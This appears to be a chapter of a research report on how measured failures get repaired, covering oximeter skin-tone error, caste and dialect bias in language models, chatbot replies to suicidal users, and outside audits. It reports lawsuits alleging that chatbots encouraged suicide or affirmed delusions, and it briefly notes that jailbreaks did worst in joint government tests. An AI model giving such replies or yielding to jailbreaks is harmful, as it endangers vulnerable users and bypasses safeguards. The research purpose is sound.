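Pulse oximeter manufacturers have had much longer to respond. Researchers documented the devices' error on darker skin in 2005, and Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a medical commentary that dates the first reports to nearly 40 years ago.

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, recommended but did not require that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a later study searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. At least one of these terms appeared in 4.1% of summaries from before the recommendation and 25% of those since 2016. The recommendation may therefore have had some effect, though most summaries still included none of them. The count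 is only a rough guide to how devices were tested, because a manufacturer could have tested one on darker skin without saying so in the summary.

The problem became prominent in 2020, when the study of Black and white patients appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic and many people were buying oximeters to use at home. The FDA issued a safety notice in 2021, consulted its outside advisers at two meetings, and published draft guidance in January 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones*.

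The draft guidance recommends testing each device on at least 150 people from three skin-tone groups, according to Healthcare Dive. A manufacturer whose device performs equally well across skin tones could say so on the label. The FDA also proposed an online list of devices that had passed its review, which hospitals could use to choose between them (Undark, 2025). But the guidance would not cover oximeters sold as general wellness products, including some that people buy for themselves, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

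In April 2026, the FDA's page for *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) still marked it as a draft, "Not for implementation," and even the final version would not be binding. So more than 20 years after the 2005 study, American manufacturers still had no specific duty to show that their devices worked on darker skin. Some may have improved them anyway, since the FDA expects certain devices already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes.

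### Caste bias in language models

BBQ and BOLD leave out caste, so a developer who relied on them had no score for it. Separate tests did cover caste, including Indian-BhED in 2023 and IndiBias in 2024. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues noted that most earlier work had concentrated on identities familiar in richer countries, and audited GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias. *IndiCASA* (2025) compared several open models on Indian stereotypes. Its caste scores ranged from 17.1 for Gemma-3 1B to 32.5 for Phi-3.5-mini, with higher scores meaning more bias.

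Journalists and campaigners could also demonstrate the problem with a single sentence. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit," a term for historically oppressed castes. Asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin," the traditionally highest caste.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results. It adapted BBQ's short stories about two people, replacing labels such as "old man" with clues such as wrinkles. For Brahmins, one clue was wearing a janeu, a sacred thread. Ten people in India checked the caste clues. Each story came with a question it didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown." On the bias score, 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means a stereotyped answer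 every time.

Vedula and colleagues tested 11 models. They then tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt, adding an instruction to be fair and five worked examples. The table shows average scores for the eight open models.

| Type of bias | Clues only | With instruction and examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.60 | 0.23 | 62% |
| Socio-economic status | 0.43 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.01 | 93% |
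| Religion | 0.11 | 0.02 | 82% |

Caste bias was the worst of the six types tested and the hardest to reduce. Some models also showed high caste bias when the stories named the caste directly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 on those stories, whereas the open models averaged 0.03 for both age and socio-economic status.

Vedula and colleagues found the least bias for gender, and they cite an estimate that about half of all research on bias in language technology concerns gender. The causal claim predicts this, but other results fit it less well. Three of the eight open models still scored above 0.3 for gender, and religion and region had low average scores without comparable attention from researchers.

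It is harder to say whether developers responded to the 2025 findings, because most of these models came out before the findings or at about the same time. Two commercial models did much better on the caste clues, with scores of 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the researchers gave each commercial model only 600 questions, or about 50 for each type of bias with clues, and didn't test earlier versions of either model. The lower scores could reflect work on caste, better training against stereotypes in general, or more frequent "unknown" answers.

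Another 2026 study, *Sima AIunty*, suggests that a low score on one test is not much reassurance. It had five families of models rate possible marriage partners. All five gave Dalit candidates lower ratings, and a higher income did little to make up for this. Gemini models showed the largest rating differences between castes. BharatGPT, designed for Indian users, also rated castes differently, so building a model for a country doesn't automatically remove that country's prejudices.

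In July 2026, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. All three gave upper-caste surnames to the most intelligent engineer and the head of a research laboratory. When asked to name someone doing manual scavenging (removing human waste by hand, which is illegal in India), Grok chose Valmiki, a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. None of the three objected to the question. When polishing an email in which a researcher self-described as "Dalit", Gemini deleted the word, while Grok was more likely to keep it. The audit shows that caste stereotypes remained easy to find, but it consists mainly of individual examples, so it can't show how often these responses occur.

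A newer model doesn't always do better on a bias test. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o for caste bias with the same sentence-completion prompts, and reported that GPT-4o refused far more of them. OpenAI had released both models before the investigation, so the comparison can't show how the company responded to it.

India has no binding requirement to test AI models for caste bias. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a benchmark for India, with questions that local experts wrote in Indian languages. The questions test knowledge and reasoning, so a model could do well on them while still assuming that a sewage cleaner is Dalit.

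### Suicide and psychosis in chatbot conversations

For chatbots and mental health, the public learned of suicides before developers published measurements. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a crisis and announced that it had improved the default model.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
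| Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that passed the automated test, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The percentages of users are small, but 0.15% is 1,500 in every million. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change considerably. The improvement rows use different comparisons. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies.

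The automated tests probably overstate the progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built them around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal replies. The old model was therefore bound to score badly, and an equally flawed new model might have scored higher because it failed on different cases.

OpenAI's older self-harm tests are more informative, although they also concentrate on difficult cases. Between August and October 2025, failure rates fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% for users who expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 19.5% to 11.0% for requests for instructions. Failures involving sexual content about minors fell by more than half, from 9.4% to 4.1%, even though this was not the announced focus of the update, so some of the progress on self-harm may have come from general improvements to the model. However,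 failures involving threatening hate barely changed, and those involving extremism rose slightly.

OpenAI's standard tests for future models already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, a change that could outlast the publicity.

Lawsuits continued in 2026. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on a suit that a Canadian mother filed in June. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a July suit by a man with bipolar disorder. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) covers a case about an Alabama woman with religious delusions. In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

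The new lawsuits are allegations and don't show that the repairs failed. The Alabama woman died in 2025, and the man with bipolar disorder had used GPT-4o, the older model that clinicians rated worse. Cases can take a year or more to reach a court, so deaths that the October update failed to prevent may appear only in later filings. The main outside estimate is that the share of harmful replies fell while their number rose, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own measurements and can't independently confirm them.

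OpenAI did not break down these results by age or language. The lawsuits involve both teenagers and adults, and a model could improve for one group and not the other. Detection may also work less well in some languages. Suppose the company's software misses most suicidal messages in Hausa because people refer to suicide indirectly. Those conversations would be missing from the estimates of how many users are in crisis and how many replies are bad, so the reported improvement would look the same whether or not the model had improved in Hausa. The example reply that OpenAI published recommends texting 988, a crisis number for people in the United States.

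### Naming, competition, law and cost

The cases differ in several ways that could explain why some failures shrank faster than others.

| | Gender classification | Pulse oximeters | Caste bias | Suicide and psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Three companies in one ranking | Attention mostly on the technology as a whole | Several models, in separate tests | Mainly OpenAI |
| Rival products | Easy to compare | Hard for buyers to compare on skin tone | No shared score | No shared score |
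| Legal pressure | Little before the first repairs | Non-binding recommendations | No binding audits in India | Many lawsuits |
| Cost of repair | New data and a software update | Trials and perhaps new hardware | Unknown | More than 170 clinicians and retraining |
| Result | Large improvement in seven months | Slow and incomplete | No clear evidence of repair | Improvement in the company's own tests |

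Publicly naming a product is not enough by itself to get a harm fixed. Researchers have named ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in work on caste, apparently with less effect than *Gender Shades* had on IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. One difference is that *Gender Shades* compared the three companies' face analysis products on the same test, so customers could see which was worst and each company had a reason not to be the last to improve. Caste researchers have used different tests, such as sentence completions, marriage ratings and stories with clues, so a company that does badly on one can cite its result on another.

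Legal pressure can take the place of competition. People in crisis rarely compare chatbots before using one, but a lawsuit over a death can be expensive for a company and bring its internal records before a court. This helps people whose injuries are severe and clear enough for a lawyer to take the case. Someone whom a model rates as a poor marriage partner because of caste may never find out, and would struggle to prove any loss.

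The cost of a repair depends partly on how it reaches people. A company that runs face analysis or a chatbot as an online service can replace the model for every customer at once. But a hospital has to buy new oximeters, and a police department has to replace its old face recognition algorithm. Repairs can also burden outsiders. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse set of training images from photographs on Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

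Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because several of them changed together. The chatbot case also reverses the order in the causal claim, because deaths attracted attention before the problem was measured. That attention probably led OpenAI both to measure the problem and to work on it, so the company might have made many of the repairs without publishing any figures. To separate the effects, an auditor could measure a dozen companies privately, publish the results for a random half, and test all of them again a year later on new material. But the auditor would have to keep quiet during that year about failures that were still hurting people.

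## How measured failures feed into training

Developers who fix a model by retraining it often base the new training data on the failures they measured. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal answers for its mental-health update, and IBM assembled more diverse photographs after *Gender Shades*. A group that nobody measured can therefore be missing from the new training data as well as from the test. The group may still benefit, but only if what the model learns from its failures on other groups carries over.

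### Where a group drops out of the loop

A model first learns from a large collection of text, which developers filter to remove low-quality writing and protect people from toxic content. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The filters can therefore leave a model with less training in understanding people who use it.

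In post-training, people may write good answers to the prompts on which the old model failed, and the new model learns to imitate them. Developers also use comparisons. A rater marks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict such choices, and the main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model on the comparisons themselves. For each pair of answers it tries to reduce

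−log σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

where *s*₁ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is than the original to give the preferred answer, *s*₂ is the same for the rejected answer, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The result shrinks as the new model moves towards the preferred answers. Training minimises the average over all pairs, so a group that supplies 2% of the pairs accounts for 2% of the terms in that average. If nobody has rated an answer in Hausa, no term concerns Hausa, and the model's Hausa changes only as a side effect.

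A reward model may judge a group's language poorly even when the data includes it. Haq and Saldías cite a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often preferred the standard version. Even this modest error can recur throughout training, because a reward model scores far more answers than people do. Developers also use ratings to train safety classifiers, and a classifier trained on few Hausa examples may miss harmful messages in Hausa or block harmless ones.

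Many developers now use a general-purpose model to do the rating. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* that such models inherit the biases of the narrow rater pools behind their training data. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They asked three models to rate the safety of prompts, each accompanied by a person's gender, race, age and education, and found that these details barely changed the scores. They count this as a strength, but it may mean that the models apply one group's standard to everyone, since human groups differ somewhat in what they call harmful.

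An unreliable judge does the most damage when a developer uses it both to choose training examples and to test the result. Suppose a model writes 100 answers in English and 100 in Hausa, and 20 in each language are harmful. The judge flags 18 of the harmful English answers but only 10 of the harmful Hausa ones, and it flags no harmless answers. The developer discards the flagged answers and trains the model to write more like the rest.

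| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before training | 20% | 20% |
| Answers kept for training | 82 | 90 |
| Harmful answers among those kept | 2 (2.4%) | 10 (11.1%) |
| Failure rate the same judge reports afterwards | 0% | 0% |

If the new model reproduces the mix of answers it learned from, more than a tenth of its Hausa answers will be harmful. The judge will report 0%, because the remaining failures are the kind it misses. A developer could honestly publish that figure, and the model has improved in both languages, but a reader would wrongly conclude that it was equally safe in both.

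### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters affects the finished model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. They then tuned separate copies of seven small open models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results.

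Copies tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points lower for toxicity than copies tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, copies tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and copies tuned on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore changed the models slightly.

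These figures don't show that Black or conservative participants produced worse models. Both groups had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings put less pressure on the models to change. GPT-4o mini judged the new answers, and two human experts had checked its judgments on only 50 responses. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings might have suited those participants better than the alternative, but the study didn't ask them whether it did.

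Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity, with agreement ranging from only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Each copy therefore learned from a mixture of individual opinions, as expected from the research on rater disagreement. The study included 138 Black participants, so each side of the comparison by ethnicity had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Participants rated answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so the groups judged partly different material.

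The way Ali and colleagues combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whether men or women gave them. The table shows how far the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell under each method.

| Treatment of disagreement | Training data | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One label for each of 1,761 answers | 0.229 |
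| Take the majority vote | One label for each of 1,761 answers | 0.158 |
| Use a single rater | One label for each of 1,761 answers | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | Roughly 250 answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that voting suppresses minority views. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, even though an average can also hide a lone objection. Each answer had only about three raters choosing between five options, so ties must have been common. The researchers broke them at random, which put majority voting at a disadvantage and may explain why it did little better than using a single rater. The poor result for unanimous answers may reflect how few there were.

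The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason to keep detailed ratings, but it doesn't show that keeping them protects a minority, because the researchers didn't ask the outvoted raters whether the new answers were less toxic to them.

The material was also narrow. Every prompt concerned gender, a single model without safety training wrote all the answers, and software translated them into German. The researchers tuned "uncensored" versions of models, which were unusually toxic to begin with. A commercial model that already avoids most insults would probably change less.

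### When badly served users leave

Developers also learn from the people who use their products, and a group can gradually disappear from that data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe how this could happen when a company repeatedly retrains a model on its current users' data. In each round, the size of a group changes as follows:

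users next round = (users now × share who stay) + new users

As a model's errors for a group rise, a smaller share of that group keeps using it. As the group shrinks, its examples count for less in the next round of training, and the model may then serve it even worse.

Suppose a product has 900 users in group A and 100 in group B. Each round, A loses 5% of its users and B loses 20%, and nobody joins.

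| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 812 | 64 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 772 | 51 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 733 | 41 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 696 | 33 | 4.5% |

After five rounds, B has less than half its original weight in the training data. The company may also think its product is improving, although the model has not improved for anyone. If the share of people who leave equals the failure rate, as in one of the paper's examples, the average failure rate falls from 6.5% to 5.7% over the five rounds, only because many of the people the model failed have left.

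The table leaves out two parts of the original model. First, new users usually arrive. If nine join A for every one who joins B, and the loss rates stay the same, B's share eventually settles at about 2.7% instead of approaching zero. Second, the loss rates can change. If retraining makes the model worse for B as B shrinks, B's members will leave faster than the table shows.

Retraining can make a model less accurate for one of two groups even if they start out equal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a classifier was at first about equally accurate for two groups of 1,000 users. Chance made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and in most runs accuracy for the smaller group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. However, the classifier was so simple that the best rule for one group was no better than guessing for the other. A large language model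 can learn several dialects at once, so improving it for one group need not make it worse for another.

The retention model also assumes that people notice bad service, can go elsewhere and decide independently of one another. In the Kano case, the daughter didn't notice the wrong answer, so she might keep using the chatbot, and the company could mistake her for a satisfied user. Someone whose employer requires a product can't stop using it. A foster child misjudged by a caseworker's software was never a user, so the model doesn't count the child.

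As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst case. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Their method minimises the highest average error that any plausible reweighting of those examples could produce. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. In practice, the method sets a cut-off η and minimises the average of

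[max(*ℓ* − η, 0)]²

where *ℓ* is the error on one example. Examples with errors below the cut-off count for nothing, while large errors count for much more than small ones. A badly served group supplies many of the large errors, so the model has to improve for that group.

In the simulation, worst-case training kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%. The researchers also tested it on an autocomplete system by asking 1,000 online workers to type tweets in either African American or Standard American English and say whether they would keep using the system. They then used the answers to simulate several rounds of retraining. Worst-case training raised retention for the African American English tweets from 70% to 85% and lowered it only slightly for the others. But the workers were assigned a dialect at random or by the researchers, not according to their own speech, and the study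 did not observe whether real users stayed.

The method can't distinguish a neglected group from bad data, which is a serious weakness. Nonsense entered by pranksters will produce large errors and receive extra weight. The largest errors may also be spread across every group rather than concentrated in one that has historically faced discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. It also can't help a group that has already disappeared from the data, because there are no examples from that group to reweight.

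### A prejudice that training left in place

Research on dialect found that training had reduced one form of racial bias in language models and left another. For *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. They measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer. The prompts didn't mention race, so the researchers called any prejudice covert. For comparison, they measured overt prejudice by asking the models about African Americans directly.

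One study compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating of the adjectives most strongly linked to them rose from 0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompts differed only in dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance.

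The prejudice could also affect decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, the models in the study convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second.

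Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers knew about overt racism, tested for it and trained against it. But common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, and standard tests didn't check whether it did. This explanation fits the causal claim well, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them alone can't show what the feedback did.

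In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training Llama 3 8B themselves with three feedback methods. Overt associations changed more readily, while the pattern of covert ones stayed much the same. Translating the feedback data into African American English did not remove the covert pattern, so adding a dialect to ordinary safety data may not be enough if the examples don't address the prejudice. Before this training, Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones.

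Later studies have found covert prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets for 12 traits. All three tended to rate the standard English versions as more intelligent, polite and articulate. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time. They generally grew when the models rated both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants may therefore get a more biased result than a test of single texts suggests.

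When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet used, the side-by-side gaps often grew. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models express less prejudice when a prompt names a race. The results may differ because safety training taught models to be careful with racial labels but not with dialect labels.

Haq and Saldías similarly found that whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 refused a request depended more on the identity a user stated than on the dialect of the instructions. They suspect that safety training makes models react to explicit words, which would help explain why it doesn't remove prejudice that dialect triggers.

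Other dialects may need separate tests. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how strongly each variety was associated with words describing tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative words, but the words differed. In the neighbour test, "shady" rose most for African American English and "foreign" for Pidgin. A developer who removed the stereotypes about one group could easily leave those about the other.

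The evidence on Pidgin is weaker than the evidence on African American English. The overall effects were small, only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change such as whether a person likes red or blue. Pidgin also raised the probability of many positive words, and of both "loud" and "quiet", which suggests that the models were partly just failing to interpret the Pidgin correctly. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

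### When repairs reach people nobody measured

Training a model to improve one quality can also improve another that the developer didn't measure. When Ali and colleagues tuned models only on toxicity ratings, emotional awareness rose by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from tuning on emotional awareness ratings. Tuning on emotional awareness ratings reduced toxicity about 60% as much as tuning on toxicity ratings did.

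How much carries over between languages seems to depend heavily on the model. In the language tests described earlier, several leading models did almost as well in African languages as in English, while some small ones did much worse. The 61-configuration study suggests that refusals of different harms share a mechanism. If they do, a fix for one harm could also carry over to others.

These comparisons can't show whether English training caused the good results, because companies rarely publish which languages their post-training covers. A large model may also get more training of every kind than a small one.

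A repair may not carry over even when a model understands the request. In one of those language studies, models often failed to refuse harmful requests even though their internal activity reflected the harm. Similarly, larger models in the study by Hofmann and colleagues understood African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers.

A repair can fail to carry over from one test format to another. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap narrowed for about half of the 12 traits. When it received both versions together, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Both tests covered the same speakers and dialect, so a developer can measure the right group and still miss the situation in which the model harms it.

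Whether an English correction would fix the Kano answer therefore depends on which model the family uses. A frontier model that can produce the six-month rule in English can probably produce it in Hausa too. A small offline model would probably need a correction written in Hausa.

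## Proposals for more representative measurement

Someone has to test a model in Hausa, and its developer has to see the result, before anyone can write a correction in Hausa. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed five main ways to make this happen.

| Proposal | Who acts | What it could correct | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage statements | Test builders and developers | False impressions of what a test covers | By a minority of benchmark builders |
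| Affected people define the harms | Local experts and users, before anyone writes prompts | Missing categories of harm | In a few projects |
| Standing outside evaluators | Funders, regulators and developers | Developers' control over inputs and raters | One-off audits, often without access or publication |
| Joint government tests | National AI institutes | Missing languages and native-speaking raters | Three rounds |
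| Legal duty to test on the deployed population | Legislators and regulators | Any of these gaps, depending on the wording | In medicine, but barely in AI |

### Stating what a test leaves out

A coverage statement lists the languages, groups, harms and settings that a test excludes. For example, the developer of the Kano chatbot might state that it tested medical advice only in English, that American clinicians graded the answers, and that it did not test the offline version or harm to people other than the user. Whoever built the test could write the statement in an hour or two.

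NAAIMES tells outside evaluators to specify what a test covers and acknowledge what it excludes. Yu and colleagues would also have evaluators state any assumptions about where and how people will use the model. Most of the safety benchmarks Yu's team reviewed don't yet name the risks they leave out.

Such a statement could have helped caseworkers in one Latin American country. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its builders excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the model still scored those children every month.

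A coverage statement, which lists what a test leaves out, doesn't fill any gap by itself. A health ministry could press developers to fill the gaps by refusing to use a model for anything on the list. Without such a buyer, a company can publish the same list at every release and never shorten it. Test builders also can't list harms they don't know about, and a general warning that results may not apply to everyone doesn't help readers identify the gaps. Researchers don't seem to have checked whether developers who publish their gaps later fill them.

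### Asking affected people first

Test builders usually choose the harms and then ask local people for examples, as PLACES did with its four fixed categories. In a participatory process, they would first ask people who see the consequences what goes wrong. In Kano, they could ask tuberculosis nurses which false beliefs make patients stop treatment, turn the answers into categories of harm, and only then pay Hausa speakers to write prompts. Other nurses would check the categories, and everyone who took part would see the results.

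In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) describe how Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with community health workers in India to build a set of tests called Samiksha. The health workers explained which terms people use and how long they want an answer to be. Bhatia and colleagues don't say whether any developer changed a model because of Samiksha.

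A grant programme for African languages gives a rough idea of the cost of more representative measurement. Teams could apply for up to $50,000 in cash and the same amount in computing credits to build or document a dataset, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft, Gates Foundation and Google.org Launch Open Call* (2026). Safety tests may cost more because they also need people who can judge harm.

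Like complaints, this method misses harms that people haven't noticed. Mihalcea and colleagues warn that participants' values may conflict, and that a developer's wish to expand may conflict with solutions designed for one community. A company that offers one product worldwide has little reason to want a different list of harms for each place. It could compromise by testing only for the harms that every community names, but this would leave out the local ones.

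### Paying outsiders to look

Outside evaluators are most useful when a developer can't choose them, exclude them or suppress their findings. They therefore need access to the system, protection from legal threats, and pay that doesn't depend on a favourable result.

They rarely have all three. Some AI companies give researchers special access, but Bhatia and colleagues note that the companies then select their own evaluators. They support voluntary promises not to penalise good-faith research, like those that protect people who look for security flaws in ordinary software. Such a promise costs a company little. Access to records of what happened to real people is more expensive and more sensitive, and the organisation using the system, rather than the developer, often holds those records.

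Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or about ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no full published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, and a British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom. Galdon Clavell and Magaard may have missed some audits, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

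Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which audited the child-welfare model in 2019 and 2020. The model's reported score of 0.94 out of 1 measured how well it ranked children by risk, but at the level that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. Its builders chose to predict separations because they were the easiest outcome to predict, but many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without being separated. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 and never released it.

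Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for this audit and published it. The auditors used 2,874 records from one hospital and found that the system was particularly likely to underestimate the risk for women aged 18 to 39. They advised the developer to recalibrate it and warn staff.

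### Is funding the main obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody is required to pay for them, and that skilled auditors will appear once somebody is. Every audit and assessment they carried out in these regions happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to fund it. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development. To their knowledge, none of them requires independent evaluation as a condition of its grants.

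Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own work supports part of this argument. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa and Asia Pacific, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a coffee-yield model in Uganda. The assessments were lighter than full audits but found problems worth fixing in every system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the budgets as modest but, surprisingly for an argument about money, give no prices.

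Much of the demand for grants is also unmet. The African-language programme received more than 800 applications, 85% of them from Africa, and funded 26, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Many people seem to want to do related work, but it is unclear from these figures how many of the rejected teams could have done it well.

Other evidence in the same paper counts against the argument. Funders paid for two complete audits, one of the child-welfare model and one of a national job-matching system, but the public saw neither. Amnesty International had money and expertise, but could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access. In Buenos Aires, experts could examine the police's facial recognition system only after a court case. They found that police had used it to search for more than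 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law limited its use to that list.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also call state capacity "the binding constraint." Their example is a landslide warning, which is useless if nobody can get it from a screen to a village. A government that lacks the staff to act on a warning will probably also struggle to act on an audit.

Skill also matters more than they acknowledge. They say their audits are cheap because they have done several hundred. This shows that an experienced firm can work in these regions when someone pays it, but not that local firms would quickly learn to do the same. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* reports that the technology for African languages still lags despite large increases in investment. That is only indirect evidence, since it concerns how well the technology works rather than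 who audits it.

The authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors, both of which they disclose. Their practical advice is better than the slogan that funding is the root problem. They want funders to write evaluation and publication into the grant agreement, before there are any findings to suppress. A funder that also required access could remove three obstacles with one contract, although local auditors would still need training.

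### Governments testing together

National AI institutes can divide a test among countries, so that native speakers check the prompts and grade the answers in each language. Their network has completed three rounds of joint testing.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | General ability, including a multilingual test | Harmful requests in conversation | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents |
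| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open model |
| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 |
| Average share of acceptable results | Not the purpose | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |

Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the first round in late 2024, mainly to learn how to test together, according to a paper by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States did not take part in the second or third round.

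In the second round, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Models' scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their scores in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. At least one model handled only about half of these acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages, a weakness that a focus on neglected languages might have missed.

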